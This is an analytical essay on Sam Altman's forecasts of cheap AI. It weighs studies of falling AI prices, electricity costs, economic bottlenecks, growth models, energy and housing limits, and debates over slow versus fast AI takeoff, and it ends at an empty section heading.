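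Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different prices. Epoch's figure tracks what a buyer would pay by always switching to the cheapest adequate model at its cheapest setting. Zhu counts every listing equally, including expensive ones that nobody needs to buy, and measures price per token rather than per answer. When Zhu weighted prices by use, which was possible for 56 models in 2025, the decline steepened from sevenfold a year to about 21-fold. That suggests an unweighted average understates how much cheaper AI became for people who used it heavily. But the per-token price of the cheapest capable listings in the full set fell only about 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, so switching to cheaper models cannot explain the whole difference.

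Zhu also tried to estimate the price of completed tasks, which are what customers ultimately want. Zhu claimed a result in the first version of the paper, in August 2026, but withdrew it in the November version. The data came from a single count of how many tokens each model uses, made in mid-2026 and applied to earlier months. They are compatible with either a rise or a fall in price. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices, so they cannot refute Epoch.

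The measures from Epoch and from Gundlach and colleagues are more relevant to Altman's claim about "a given level of AI", because a buyer who wants a fixed level of ability can switch models. They support a price fall of between fivefold and 13-fold a year on the tests used, which mostly have short answers that a computer can mark. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that developers tune models to well-known tests, although it says this probably can't explain the whole decline.

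### What ten years of compounding does

Small differences in how fast AI gets cheaper each year become large over a decade. If its price falls tenfold every year, AI will be 10 billion times cheaper after ten years. If the price falls fivefold every year, AI will be about 10 million times cheaper, and will cost about a thousand times more than it would at the faster rate.

| What is priced | Yearly change | If it continued for ten years |
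|---|---|---|
| A given level of AI (Altman) | 10-fold fall | 10 billion times cheaper |
| Cheapest route to a set test score (Roodman) | 13-fold fall | About 140 billion times cheaper |
| Running a test at a set score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold fall | 10 million to 10 billion times cheaper |
| A token at constant quality (Zhu) | 1.7-fold fall | About 160 times cheaper |
| Running the best model on a test (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3- to 18-fold rise | No budget could sustain it |

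The ten-year figures are simple arithmetic. None of the studies forecasts that its rate will last.

Ten billion is close to the world's population of a little over eight billion. This may be where Altman's 2035 line comes from. If a certain sum bought one person's worth of AI work in 2025, it would buy ten billion people's worth ten years later. He never shows the calculation, so this is an inference. At fivefold a year, the same sum would buy the work of a large city's population, and at Zhu's rate it would buy the work of about 160 people.

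Epoch's data pose a more specific problem for Altman's 2035 forecast, because the price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. According to Hindustan Times, the price drops by about 66 percent a quarter at first but by 32 percent a quarter after two years, which slows the annual decline from about 75-fold to just under fivefold. One explanation is that a company can charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up. Altman's forecast follows a single level of ability, that of the people of 2025, for a decade, so most of the decline would happen at the slower rate. If price cuts slowed steadily over the first two years and then stayed at 32 percent a quarter, the price would fall about 80 million-fold. That would still transform the economics of thinking, but it is less than a hundredth of ten billion.

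The causes of the decline support the same conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues isolated the effect of competition by comparing all models with open-weight ones, which earn their sellers little profit because anyone can download and run them. They estimate that better algorithms make AI about three times cheaper each year, and they assume that hardware costs fall 30 percent a year. Together these make AI a little over four times cheaper each year, and the rest of the decline comes mostly from shrinking profit margins. Margins can shrink only until they reach zero, while algorithms and chips can keep improving. If only those two improvements continued at the same rate, AI would be about two million times cheaper in ten years.

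### Why bills rise while prices fall

HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI* reports that in June 2026 Altman said cost had suddenly become a huge issue for OpenAI's customers, after never having been one. It was the second most common concern he heard from them. Cost became a concern despite three years of collapsing prices because people move to better models and give them longer jobs.

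Although the price of a fixed capability has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on sale on their tests rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. They explain this with a hypothetical case in which the price of running a model falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times more computing, so the newest results cost ten times more. When they held the cost of the test constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast.

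List prices follow a similar pattern. In autumn 2026, OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and advertised it as close to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price, according to TheZvi. That implies Astra cost about $10 and $50. GPT-4 cost $30 and $60 in 2023, so an output token from OpenAI's best model had become only about a sixth cheaper in three and a half years, although the model was far more capable.

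The hardest problems can take enormous amounts of computing. OpenAI spent about $10 million on its Navier–Stokes proof and several hundred million dollars on its mathematics research as a whole, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). indy100's *Sam Altman is under fire from critics again for ‘disgusting’ AI remarks* reports that Altman told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that models might someday spend billions of dollars on one valuable problem. But some hard problems cost little to solve. TheZvi describes how Anthropic employees met a physicist's public challenge to do a very long calculation in particle theory, using about $100 of computing.

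Agents also raise the bill. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that an agent working on code uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several rounds. Most of these are input tokens, because at each step the agent rereads much of the same material, including the files, the results so far and its own earlier notes. Token use also varies widely from one run to the next, which makes it hard for a company to set a budget.

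Researchers disagree about whether AI agents are becoming more capable only because their budgets are growing. The philosopher Toby Ord asks whether agents cost more per hour of human work as the tasks they can do get longer. He warns that testers' total spending cannot answer this, because they sometimes spend just enough to get a model's best performance and sometimes many times more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that progress at a fixed cost is just as fast. It measured how long a task models can complete for a set fraction of what a person would charge. It found that the longer tasks models complete are not unusually expensive for their length, though it concedes that models probably succeed on the cheaper ones. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more training does not seem to remove them. It also thinks that training methods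 have become much more efficient since the models on which he based his worry.

Altman's claim still holds as he stated it, because it was about the price of "a given level" of AI. His promise of "unlimited genius" for everyone is harder to support if "genius" means the best system available at the time, because the price of the best systems has risen.

He also predicts that lower prices "lead to much more use", and this has been true. HotNews.ro reports that OpenAI's heaviest user now uses about 100 billion tokens a month, compared with about 100,000 for the heaviest user six years earlier, a millionfold increase. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold over much the same period. In this one extreme case, consumption grew far faster than prices fell. At $2 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $200,000 a month.

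Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises, but this doesn't always happen. *Sam Altman's Explanation*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, gives the example of Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines. Sequencing became much cheaper, yet the newsletter's forecast is that Illumina's revenue will be about flat between 2021 and 2026. AI companies' revenue could also stop growing if demand stops growing faster than prices fall.

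### Electricity as a floor

Altman expects the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity once machines build the data centres. A company that sells AI must pay for chips, buildings, staff and research as well as power. For the price to fall that far, automation would have to bring the other costs close to zero, and competition would have to force companies to pass the savings on to customers.

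Altman says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $0.000034, so one dollar already pays for the electricity for nearly 30,000 queries. A billion queries a day would need about 14 megawatts of continuous power, a small fraction of what one large data centre uses.

Altman does not say how OpenAI arrived at 0.34 watt-hours, which models the figure covers, or whether it includes cooling and idle machines. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a real number but complained that plenty was missing. Outside estimates are close, though. Epoch AI had independently calculated about 0.3 watt-hours, which it considered more likely too high than too low. Its later overview gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the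 model.

Energy use varies widely around Altman's average of 0.34 watt-hours per query. Epoch thought that very long inputs could raise a query's energy use to between 2.5 and 40 watt-hours, according to PC Gamer. An agent can use far more. If a coding task took 1,200 times the energy of Altman's average query, it would use about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, as much as an oven uses in about 20 minutes. That estimate is probably too high, because rereading stored text takes less energy than writing new text. But energy use still varies too much to estimate AI's total by multiplying the number of users by 0.34. Altman said it was fair to be concerned about the total, according to The Indian Express' *‘Humans use lot of energy too’*.

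Even for a long agent task, the electricity would cost about four cents. That favours Altman's view that power is no obstacle to cheap AI, but it also means that convergence on the cost of electricity can deliver only a small part of the decline he forecasts. A 500-token reply at GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10 per million tokens costs half a cent, about 150 times as much as the electricity for Altman's average query. If every other cost disappeared, the price could fall only 150-fold, which would take little more than two years at a tenfold decline a year. The rest of a ten-billion-fold decline would have to come from cheaper energy, or from better chips and algorithms that use less energy for the same work, so robots that build data centres would not be enough.

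Scarcity could also keep prices well above cost. In a talk at Stanford in June 2026, Altman said that a shortage of computing would in some sense last as long as AI keeps improving, because demand would grow faster than anyone could build hardware, according to 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*. When buyers compete for too few chips, the price depends on what the highest bidder will pay, even if electricity is cheap. Altman wants to build so much computing capacity that nobody has to ration it, or to "just flood the market", as Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* records. But if he is right about demand, any surplus may be temporary.

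### "Too cheap to meter"

Altman took the phrase "too cheap to meter" from the early years of nuclear power. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used it in a speech to science writers in New York in September 1954 to describe the electricity their children would enjoy. Historians still argue about whether he meant nuclear fission or fusion, which the government was then researching in secret. Household electricity is still metered. Uranium is cheap per unit of electricity, but customers also have to pay for the nuclear power stations, which are very expensive to build.

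AI has a similar cost structure, with cheap power and expensive equipment. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* reports that at the March 2026 conference, Altman called "too cheap to meter" an old energy industry phrase "that didn't quite work", but still named it as his goal. He also said there that people would buy intelligence from companies like his "on a meter".

A service can be too cheap to meter without being free. Many broadband companies charge a flat monthly fee because each customer's use is not worth measuring, and ChatGPT's subscriptions work in roughly the same way. A flat fee suits a product that people use for a few minutes at a time, but it suits an agent much less well, because an agent can work around the clock. Altman expects the next phase to be AI that runs constantly without being asked, and TheZvi reports that OpenAI cut some of its subscribers'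 usage limits in autumn 2026. The simple question-and-answer use that Altman measured at 0.34 watt-hours is already too cheap to meter for many people, and may well become so more generally.

Business customers see an advantage in metered pricing. In October 2026, Altman called tokens "fake" as a measure of business value and said he would rather not charge by them, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Questions AI Token-Based Pricing, Calls Tokens ‘Fake’ Business Units*. Huxiu reports that OpenAI had planned to stop charging by the token for its next models, but customers objected because they feared they would overpay without a unit to count. Some told Altman they would accept a higher bill and an inflated token count as long as they could see what they were paying for.

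## Would cheap intelligence bring abundance?

Even if AI becomes very cheap, supplying houses, medicine and transport will take more than intelligence. Altman sees energy as the other main limit on progress, because it is "the ability to make ideas happen". He writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that with plenty of intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else".

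In Altman's account, cheap intelligence would make goods cheap through faster science and through robots that build more robots, chip factories and data centres. His "energy" is a narrow term for the ability to make ideas happen, since building a hospital also takes steel, land, builders, planning permission and time. He expects robots to supply some of these, but much of the rest would have to come from "good governance".

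### Faster science

Altman calls scientific progress the biggest driver of overall progress, and he imagines researchers doing a decade's work in a year, or even a month. Many economists share his premise. Benjamin Jones writes in *AI in Research & Development* that AI's effect on research is arguably its most important economic effect, because it could change the rate of growth.

But more research has not reliably brought more growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. One explanation is that new ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include this in a model of growth. With *Q* for the stock of ideas, *R* for the resources spent on research and *q* for a constant, their settings give:

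growth rate of *Q* = *q* × *R* / *Q*³

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten and effort then stays at that level. The stock grows ten times as fast at first, but growth returns to its old rate once the stock has slightly more than doubled. Science would speed up for good only if research effort kept rising. Falling AI prices could make it possible to keep increasing the amount of thinking that goes into research, but not the amount of laboratory work.

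As evidence that the speed-up has begun, Altman writes that "we already hear from scientists" that they are two or three times more productive than before AI. He names no scientists and cites no measurements. The economist Robin Hanson asked about their wages. If a chemist produced three times as much of what her employer values, rival employers should be bidding up her pay. Flat wages would not disprove the claim, because universities often pay by rank and most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people who never pay for it. Still, a rise in pay would be better evidence than the scientists' own impressions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of early coding tools that found modest or no measurable effects, even though developers thought the tools helped.

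### Robots that build robots

Altman imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way" and that those robots then take over the supply chain. He writes that progress would "obviously be quite different", but how different depends on how long the robots would take to double their number, which he doesn't say.

Suppose each robot's share of the work yields *b* new robots a year, and a fifth of all robots wear out each year. The number of robots then grows at a rate of *b* − 0.2 a year and doubles every 0.69 / (*b* − 0.2) years.

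| New robots per robot per year (*b*) | Doubling time | Time from 1 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 months | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| 0.25 | 14 years | 138 years |
| 0.2 | Never doubles | Never |

If the loop began in 2030, the first row would give a billion robots by 2037, in time for the abundance that Altman expects in the 2030s. The second row would not give a billion until 2053. Nobody can yet say which row is realistic, because no robots run a supply chain.

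While a robot builds houses or grows food, it can't build other robots. If *b* is 0.5 and half the robots work for consumers, the effective rate is 0.25, and the wait for a billion robots grows from 23 years to 138. People would therefore have to choose between more goods now and faster growth in the number of robots. The loop also depends on robots being able to make every part of a robot. If people still had to make one component, such as a precision gear, the number of robots could grow only as fast as the supply of gears.

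### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

The gear is an example of a bottleneck, an input or task that limits total output no matter how plentiful the other inputs become. The main economic objection to Altman's promise of abundance is that bottlenecks could limit it.

A laboratory might need a month of analysis and then a month of experiments for each result. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, a result would take 1.1 months instead of two, and output would rise by about 80 percent. Even if the analysis took no time, output would only double, because each result would still need a month of experiments.

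Economists describe how easily more of one task can make up for less of another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti work out what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs. Output rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

The laboratory is the case in which both *s* and *σ* are one half, and the factor is 2. For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 1 percent. Cognitive labour, by their rough estimate, is a third of GDP, and if AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 19 percent. (A blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects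 of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), also gives 19 percent but describes the automated part as half of all inputs. With *σ* at 0.3, half would give about 35 percent.)

These results depend heavily on *σ*. Automating all cognitive labour adds 50 percent to GDP if *σ* is 0.5, and more than triples GDP if *σ* is 0.75. If *σ* is 1 or more, output has no limit.

Computing is an example of an input that became almost free. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the internet. The comparison between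 AI and the transistor in *Three Observations* therefore gives some reason to doubt that AI will speed up growth.

Altman could reply that a transistor cannot choose what to compute, whereas AI increasingly can. AI would then speed up the slow tasks as well as the fast ones, with robots doing the physical work. Jones and Tonetti accept that this is possible, but in their model the largest gains come only when the last tasks are automated. If AI and robots did 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. People would still do the other 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti suggest might include rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

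### How fast could the economy grow?

Altman writes that the growth ahead "looks astonishing", but he gives no figure. Economists' estimates range from almost no effect to infinite income.

One of the lowest estimates is from Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, or less than 1 percent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent over the decade. Jones and Tonetti report both estimates.

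In models at the other end, growth explodes. Anton Korinek has developed several with different colleagues, and Epoch AI published one in 2025. These models extend Altman's robot loop to the whole economy. AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, so no slow human task remains. Output is then *B* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *B* is what a unit of machines produces in a year. Suppose people invest a fifth of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows at a rate of 0.2*B* − 0.05. If *B* is 0.4, roughly today's ratio of output to capital, the stock grows 3 percent a year. Growth rises to 11 percent if *B* doubles and 27 percent if it quadruples. Machines also do the research that raises *B*, so growth keeps accelerating.

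Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that one framework can produce the results of both kinds of model. Bottlenecks may restrain growth as long as some tasks need people, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of goods and ideas. The dispute is mostly about whether and when AI will take over the last tasks that need people.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures to see how much the timing matters. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with no acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some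 do, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. The fast simulation starts at 4.2 percent growth, about double the actual rate, so it is better treated as an illustration than a forecast.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast case is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes the divide largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

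The slow forecast also depends on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic". From its answers they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

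History partly supports Altman. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since then. In slides from February 2026, Charles Jones also says he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees with Altman mainly about speed. GDP may also be the wrong measure of the benefit, because it hardly reflects longer lives. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than anything AI does for growth.

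### What studies have measured so far

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because developers adopted AI early and record every step of their work. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (accepted changes to code). By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to AI.

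Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. The company responded by automating reviews, and the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of pull requests that developers later had to undo did not increase, though this is a coarse measure of quality. The case gives some support both to bottleneck theorists, because reviewers were overloaded, and to Altman, because AI quickly took over much of their work.

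The company was an unusually good place to use AI, with no limits on token use, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. Even there, AI raised output by about 44 percent in newer code but by only 12 percent in code from before 2022, a gain that was not statistically significant. Most of the economy is more like the older code, because people have to fit AI into systems they built without it.

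*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work further, from writing code to releasing software. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. With the full range of AI tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180 percent more sets of changes, but released only 30 percent more software. From how much the gains shrink between writing and release, the paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

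The study also found more new apps in three of four large app marketplaces, with little change in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which may provide some of the benefit. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the most independent coding agents were designed without the ability to release software, so their effect on releases is still unknown.

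The pattern looks similar outside software, though the evidence is weaker. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year before. But profit is a poor measure of abundance. If AI lowers costs for every company in an industry, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

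### Where would the energy come from?

Altman promises abundant energy as well as abundant intelligence, but at first more AI means less energy for everyone else. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. OpenAI's finance chief endorsed a rule of thumb that each gigawatt brings in $10 billion of revenue a year. By that rule, an AI industry with $1 trillion in yearly revenue would need about 100 gigawatts, around a fifth of all the electricity Americans use.

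Altman has treated energy as a constraint since *The Intelligence Age*. The summary of his Conversations with Tyler interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, names energy as the binding constraint on building more chips. Building power stations would not be enough, because a data centre also needs a grid connection, and Texas paused connections in 2026. New power lines require land, equipment, construction workers and the agreement of people who live along the route. AI can help an engineer plan a route in an afternoon, but hearings and construction may still take years.

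The forecast for the 2030s would require electricity supply to grow much faster than it has in recent decades. World electricity use has grown by roughly 3 percent a year over that period, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take almost 80 years. A tenfold increase in ten years would require growth of about 26 percent a year.

Abundant energy is physically possible. The Sun delivers more energy to the Earth in two hours than people use in a year, but there is too little equipment to collect and distribute it. Robots that could make and install solar panels, batteries and power lines would ease that shortage, so abundant energy depends on the robot loop and its unknown doubling time. It also depends on demand. If lower prices keep leading people to use much more AI, data centres could take most of the new electricity, and household bills might fall only a little.

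### Land, luxury and rent

Altman expects land and luxury goods to be exceptions to falling prices, and he thinks their prices may rise even more steeply than those of other goods fall. Some luxuries, such as front-row seats at a concert, are expensive because few people can have them, and better machines cannot provide them to everyone.

Land is a more serious exception, because everyone needs somewhere to live. Charles Jones notes in his slides that scarcity lies in bottlenecks, so their owners earn high returns. If most goods become cheap, people will have more money left over to compete for homes in desirable places, and much of that money could go to landowners.

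If a household spends 30 percent of its income on rent and the rest on everything else, its total costs would fall by only 5 percent if its rent doubled and the price of everything else halved. Even if everything else became free, the household would be worse off if its rent rose to more than three and a third times its old level. A family that owns its home would gain in both cases. The abundance the essays promise would therefore benefit tenants in expensive cities much less than homeowners.

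Housing costs need not rise as much as land prices. Rent covers the building as well as the land, and robots could make the building much cheaper. Cheap construction would also let developers put more homes on each plot, which spreads the cost of the land among more households. But they can do this only where the law allows taller or denser buildings. Many cities forbid them in most neighbourhoods, often because existing residents object, and cheap intelligence and energy would not remove those objections.

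## Why do the essays expect the transition to feel smooth?

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that living through the transition will probably feel "impressive but manageable", because the exponential curve is smooth and people quickly get used to each new wonder. He asks readers to compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years were actually like. His argument does not rely on abundance being delayed, although planning rules and missing power lines may delay it.

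### One smooth curve

Suppose that some quantity *x* starts at *x*₀ and doubles every *T* months. After *t* months it has grown to:

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If *x* doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) over any 12 months. If *T* is 12, *x* always grows 1,024-fold over the next ten years, and its level ten years ago is always about a thousandth of today's. So Altman is right that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point, and that no date on it marks the start of the change. People who coped with the last doubling have some reason to expect to cope with the next.

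This reassurance depends on a fixed doubling time. If AI does the research that improves AI, each doubling adds to the research effort and could bring the next one sooner. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which delays the next doubling. The table shows how the balance between these two effects changes the result when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| How long each doubling takes | Growth after three years |
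|---|---|
| 25 percent longer than the one before | About 6-fold |
| The same time as the one before | 8-fold |
| 20 percent less than the one before | About 17-fold |
| Half as long as the one before | Unlimited, after only two years |

In the last row, the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 24 months. This curve follows d*x*/d*t* = *ax*², where *a* is a constant, while an exponential follows d*x*/d*t* = *ax*. Real AI systems would run short of chips or power long before reaching infinity. Still, anyone who predicted the second year's growth from the first year's would be badly wrong, even though the curve has no jump before the end.

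Altman also does not say what his curve measures. In *Three Observations* he claims that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources. If so, intelligence rises in a straight line when resources grow exponentially, and that line never looks vertical. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

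Altman claims, however, that the value of AI grows faster than exponentially with intelligence. If intelligence rises in a straight line over time, the doubling time of that value keeps shrinking. His own claims therefore imply that the curve that matters most to people's lives, the value of AI, does not look the same from every point.

### How much changes while people adjust

Even if the doubling time never changes, people may not be able to keep up. Passing a law or training a doctor takes years, however fast AI improves. If the doubling time is *T* months and an adjustment takes *L* months, AI advances by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) in the meantime.

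| AI doubles every | Change in one year | Change in three years | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 1,024 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times | About 1 billion times |

A law can realistically take three years to make. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. Over three years, AI would get eight times further along if it doubled every twelve months, and 512 times further along if it doubled every four months, which is close to recent estimates for METR's time horizons.

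These multiples do not measure disruption directly. Multiplying a time horizon by 512 takes an agent from one-minute tasks to tasks that take a working day. Multiplying it by 512 again takes the agent to tasks that take about two years of work. The two steps are the same size on a logarithmic chart, but they would look very different to an employer.

The calculation may also exaggerate the problem, because people do not have to adapt to every level of AI in turn. A school that adopts AI tutors in 2030 can skip the models of 2026. AI could also shorten the adjustment, for instance by helping officials draft rules or teaching staff to use new tools. If *L* fell as fast as *T*, people would face the same amount of change during each adjustment, and the transition could stay gentle at any speed. Altman seems to assume something like this when he predicts that people will "assimilate new tools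 quickly". He offers the industrial revolution as a recent example, but workers then had decades to adjust, so it is weak evidence of how much *L* can shrink.

### Is the calm so far good evidence?

The most direct reply to Altman is *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He accepts for the sake of argument that the takeoff has started, and calls the present the "calm before the storm". He argues that the world would look strange once superintelligence is built, but not when it is merely close. He is therefore unpersuaded by the common retort that a violent singularity has not happened yet.

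The reply is mostly right. An observation supports one theory over another only if the first theory made it more likely than the other did. Someone who expects a gentle singularity and someone who expects a violent one would both predict quiet years while AI still needs people for most work. The calm does count against the view that a system like GPT-4 would upend society by itself.

Altman's metaphor that humanity is "past the event horizon" gives no reason to expect the rest of the transition to be smooth just because the start was. According to general relativity, an astronaut who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special at the event horizon. The forces that tear the astronaut apart come later.

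The 2020s may also feel calm because people have not yet made much use of AI. Altman writes that most people are "pretty used to" living with it. Zvi thinks that they have mostly found ways to ignore it, and that even he has not worked out everything the latest models can do. If he is right, the calm could end when people start using more of what AI can already do.

Zvi also disputes Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He points out that some changes kill people and others leave them unable to compete with something far more capable. Altman expects people and machines to merge slowly, but Zvi notes that in chess the period of partnership was short. For a while, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but then the person stopped adding anything. People still play chess because they enjoy watching other people play. Altman also relies on this motive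 when he predicts future jobs, but it would not keep people in charge of a laboratory or a company.

Some people who share Altman's forecast do not expect the transition to feel manageable. Clark, who told the IMF that the singularity had begun, said in the same speech that the faster pace of science would feel "confusing and disorienting".

### Slow and fast takeoffs

Researchers argued about the speed of takeoff long before ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, thought that a single AI project would probably make a sudden leap at some point, over weeks or hours rather than years. Its system would then be far ahead of all others, and the rest of the world would have had little warning.

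Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued that takeoff would be slower. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable, so AI should earn trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. By his test, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the usual rate, so even his slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

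Tom Davidson, who models AI's effect on growth, estimated the speed of such a takeoff. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is gradual and continuous at every point but still terrifying to descend. By Davidson's estimate, if a government started work on a law when AI could do 20 percent of jobs and took three years to pass it, AI would be able to do all jobs by the time it passed.

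A takeoff can be smooth without being slow. Altman's phrase "bit by bit" rules out Yudkowsky's sudden leap but not Davidson's four-year takeoff. Christiano does not find a continuous takeoff reassuring. In November 2026, Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year, and that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn about the possibility.

Altman has long preferred a slow takeoff, though he has not always expected one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 OpenAI post, he argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulation. He also judged a slower takeoff "easier to make safe". But he expected the transition to go "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it started slowly, which does not fit well with a curve that feels the same throughout.

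The post also compared four scenarios in a two-by-two grid, with AGI coming soon or late and the takeoff being slow or fast, as preserved in a LessWrong forum copy, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was AGI soon with a slow takeoff. The reasoning was that if AGI came late, the world would already have a large stock of chips, and a new discovery could run on all of them at once. Building AGI early would avoid this. The argument has weakened since, because OpenAI and its rivals are now building computing capacity as fast as they can.

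According to The Verge, Altman said at the DealBook Summit in December 2024 that society has a lot of inertia, so not much might change in the first couple of years after AGI, "and then maybe a lot changes". But at an event in India in February 2026, he said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," and called this "stressful and anxiety-inducing". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports that he based this forecast on the models OpenAI was already using internally to speed up its research.

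That July, he was still describing progress as a smooth exponential. The curve can be smooth and still be steeper than he first thought, but a steeper curve leaves less time to adjust, and the promise of a gentle transition depends on that time.

### A decade of research in a month

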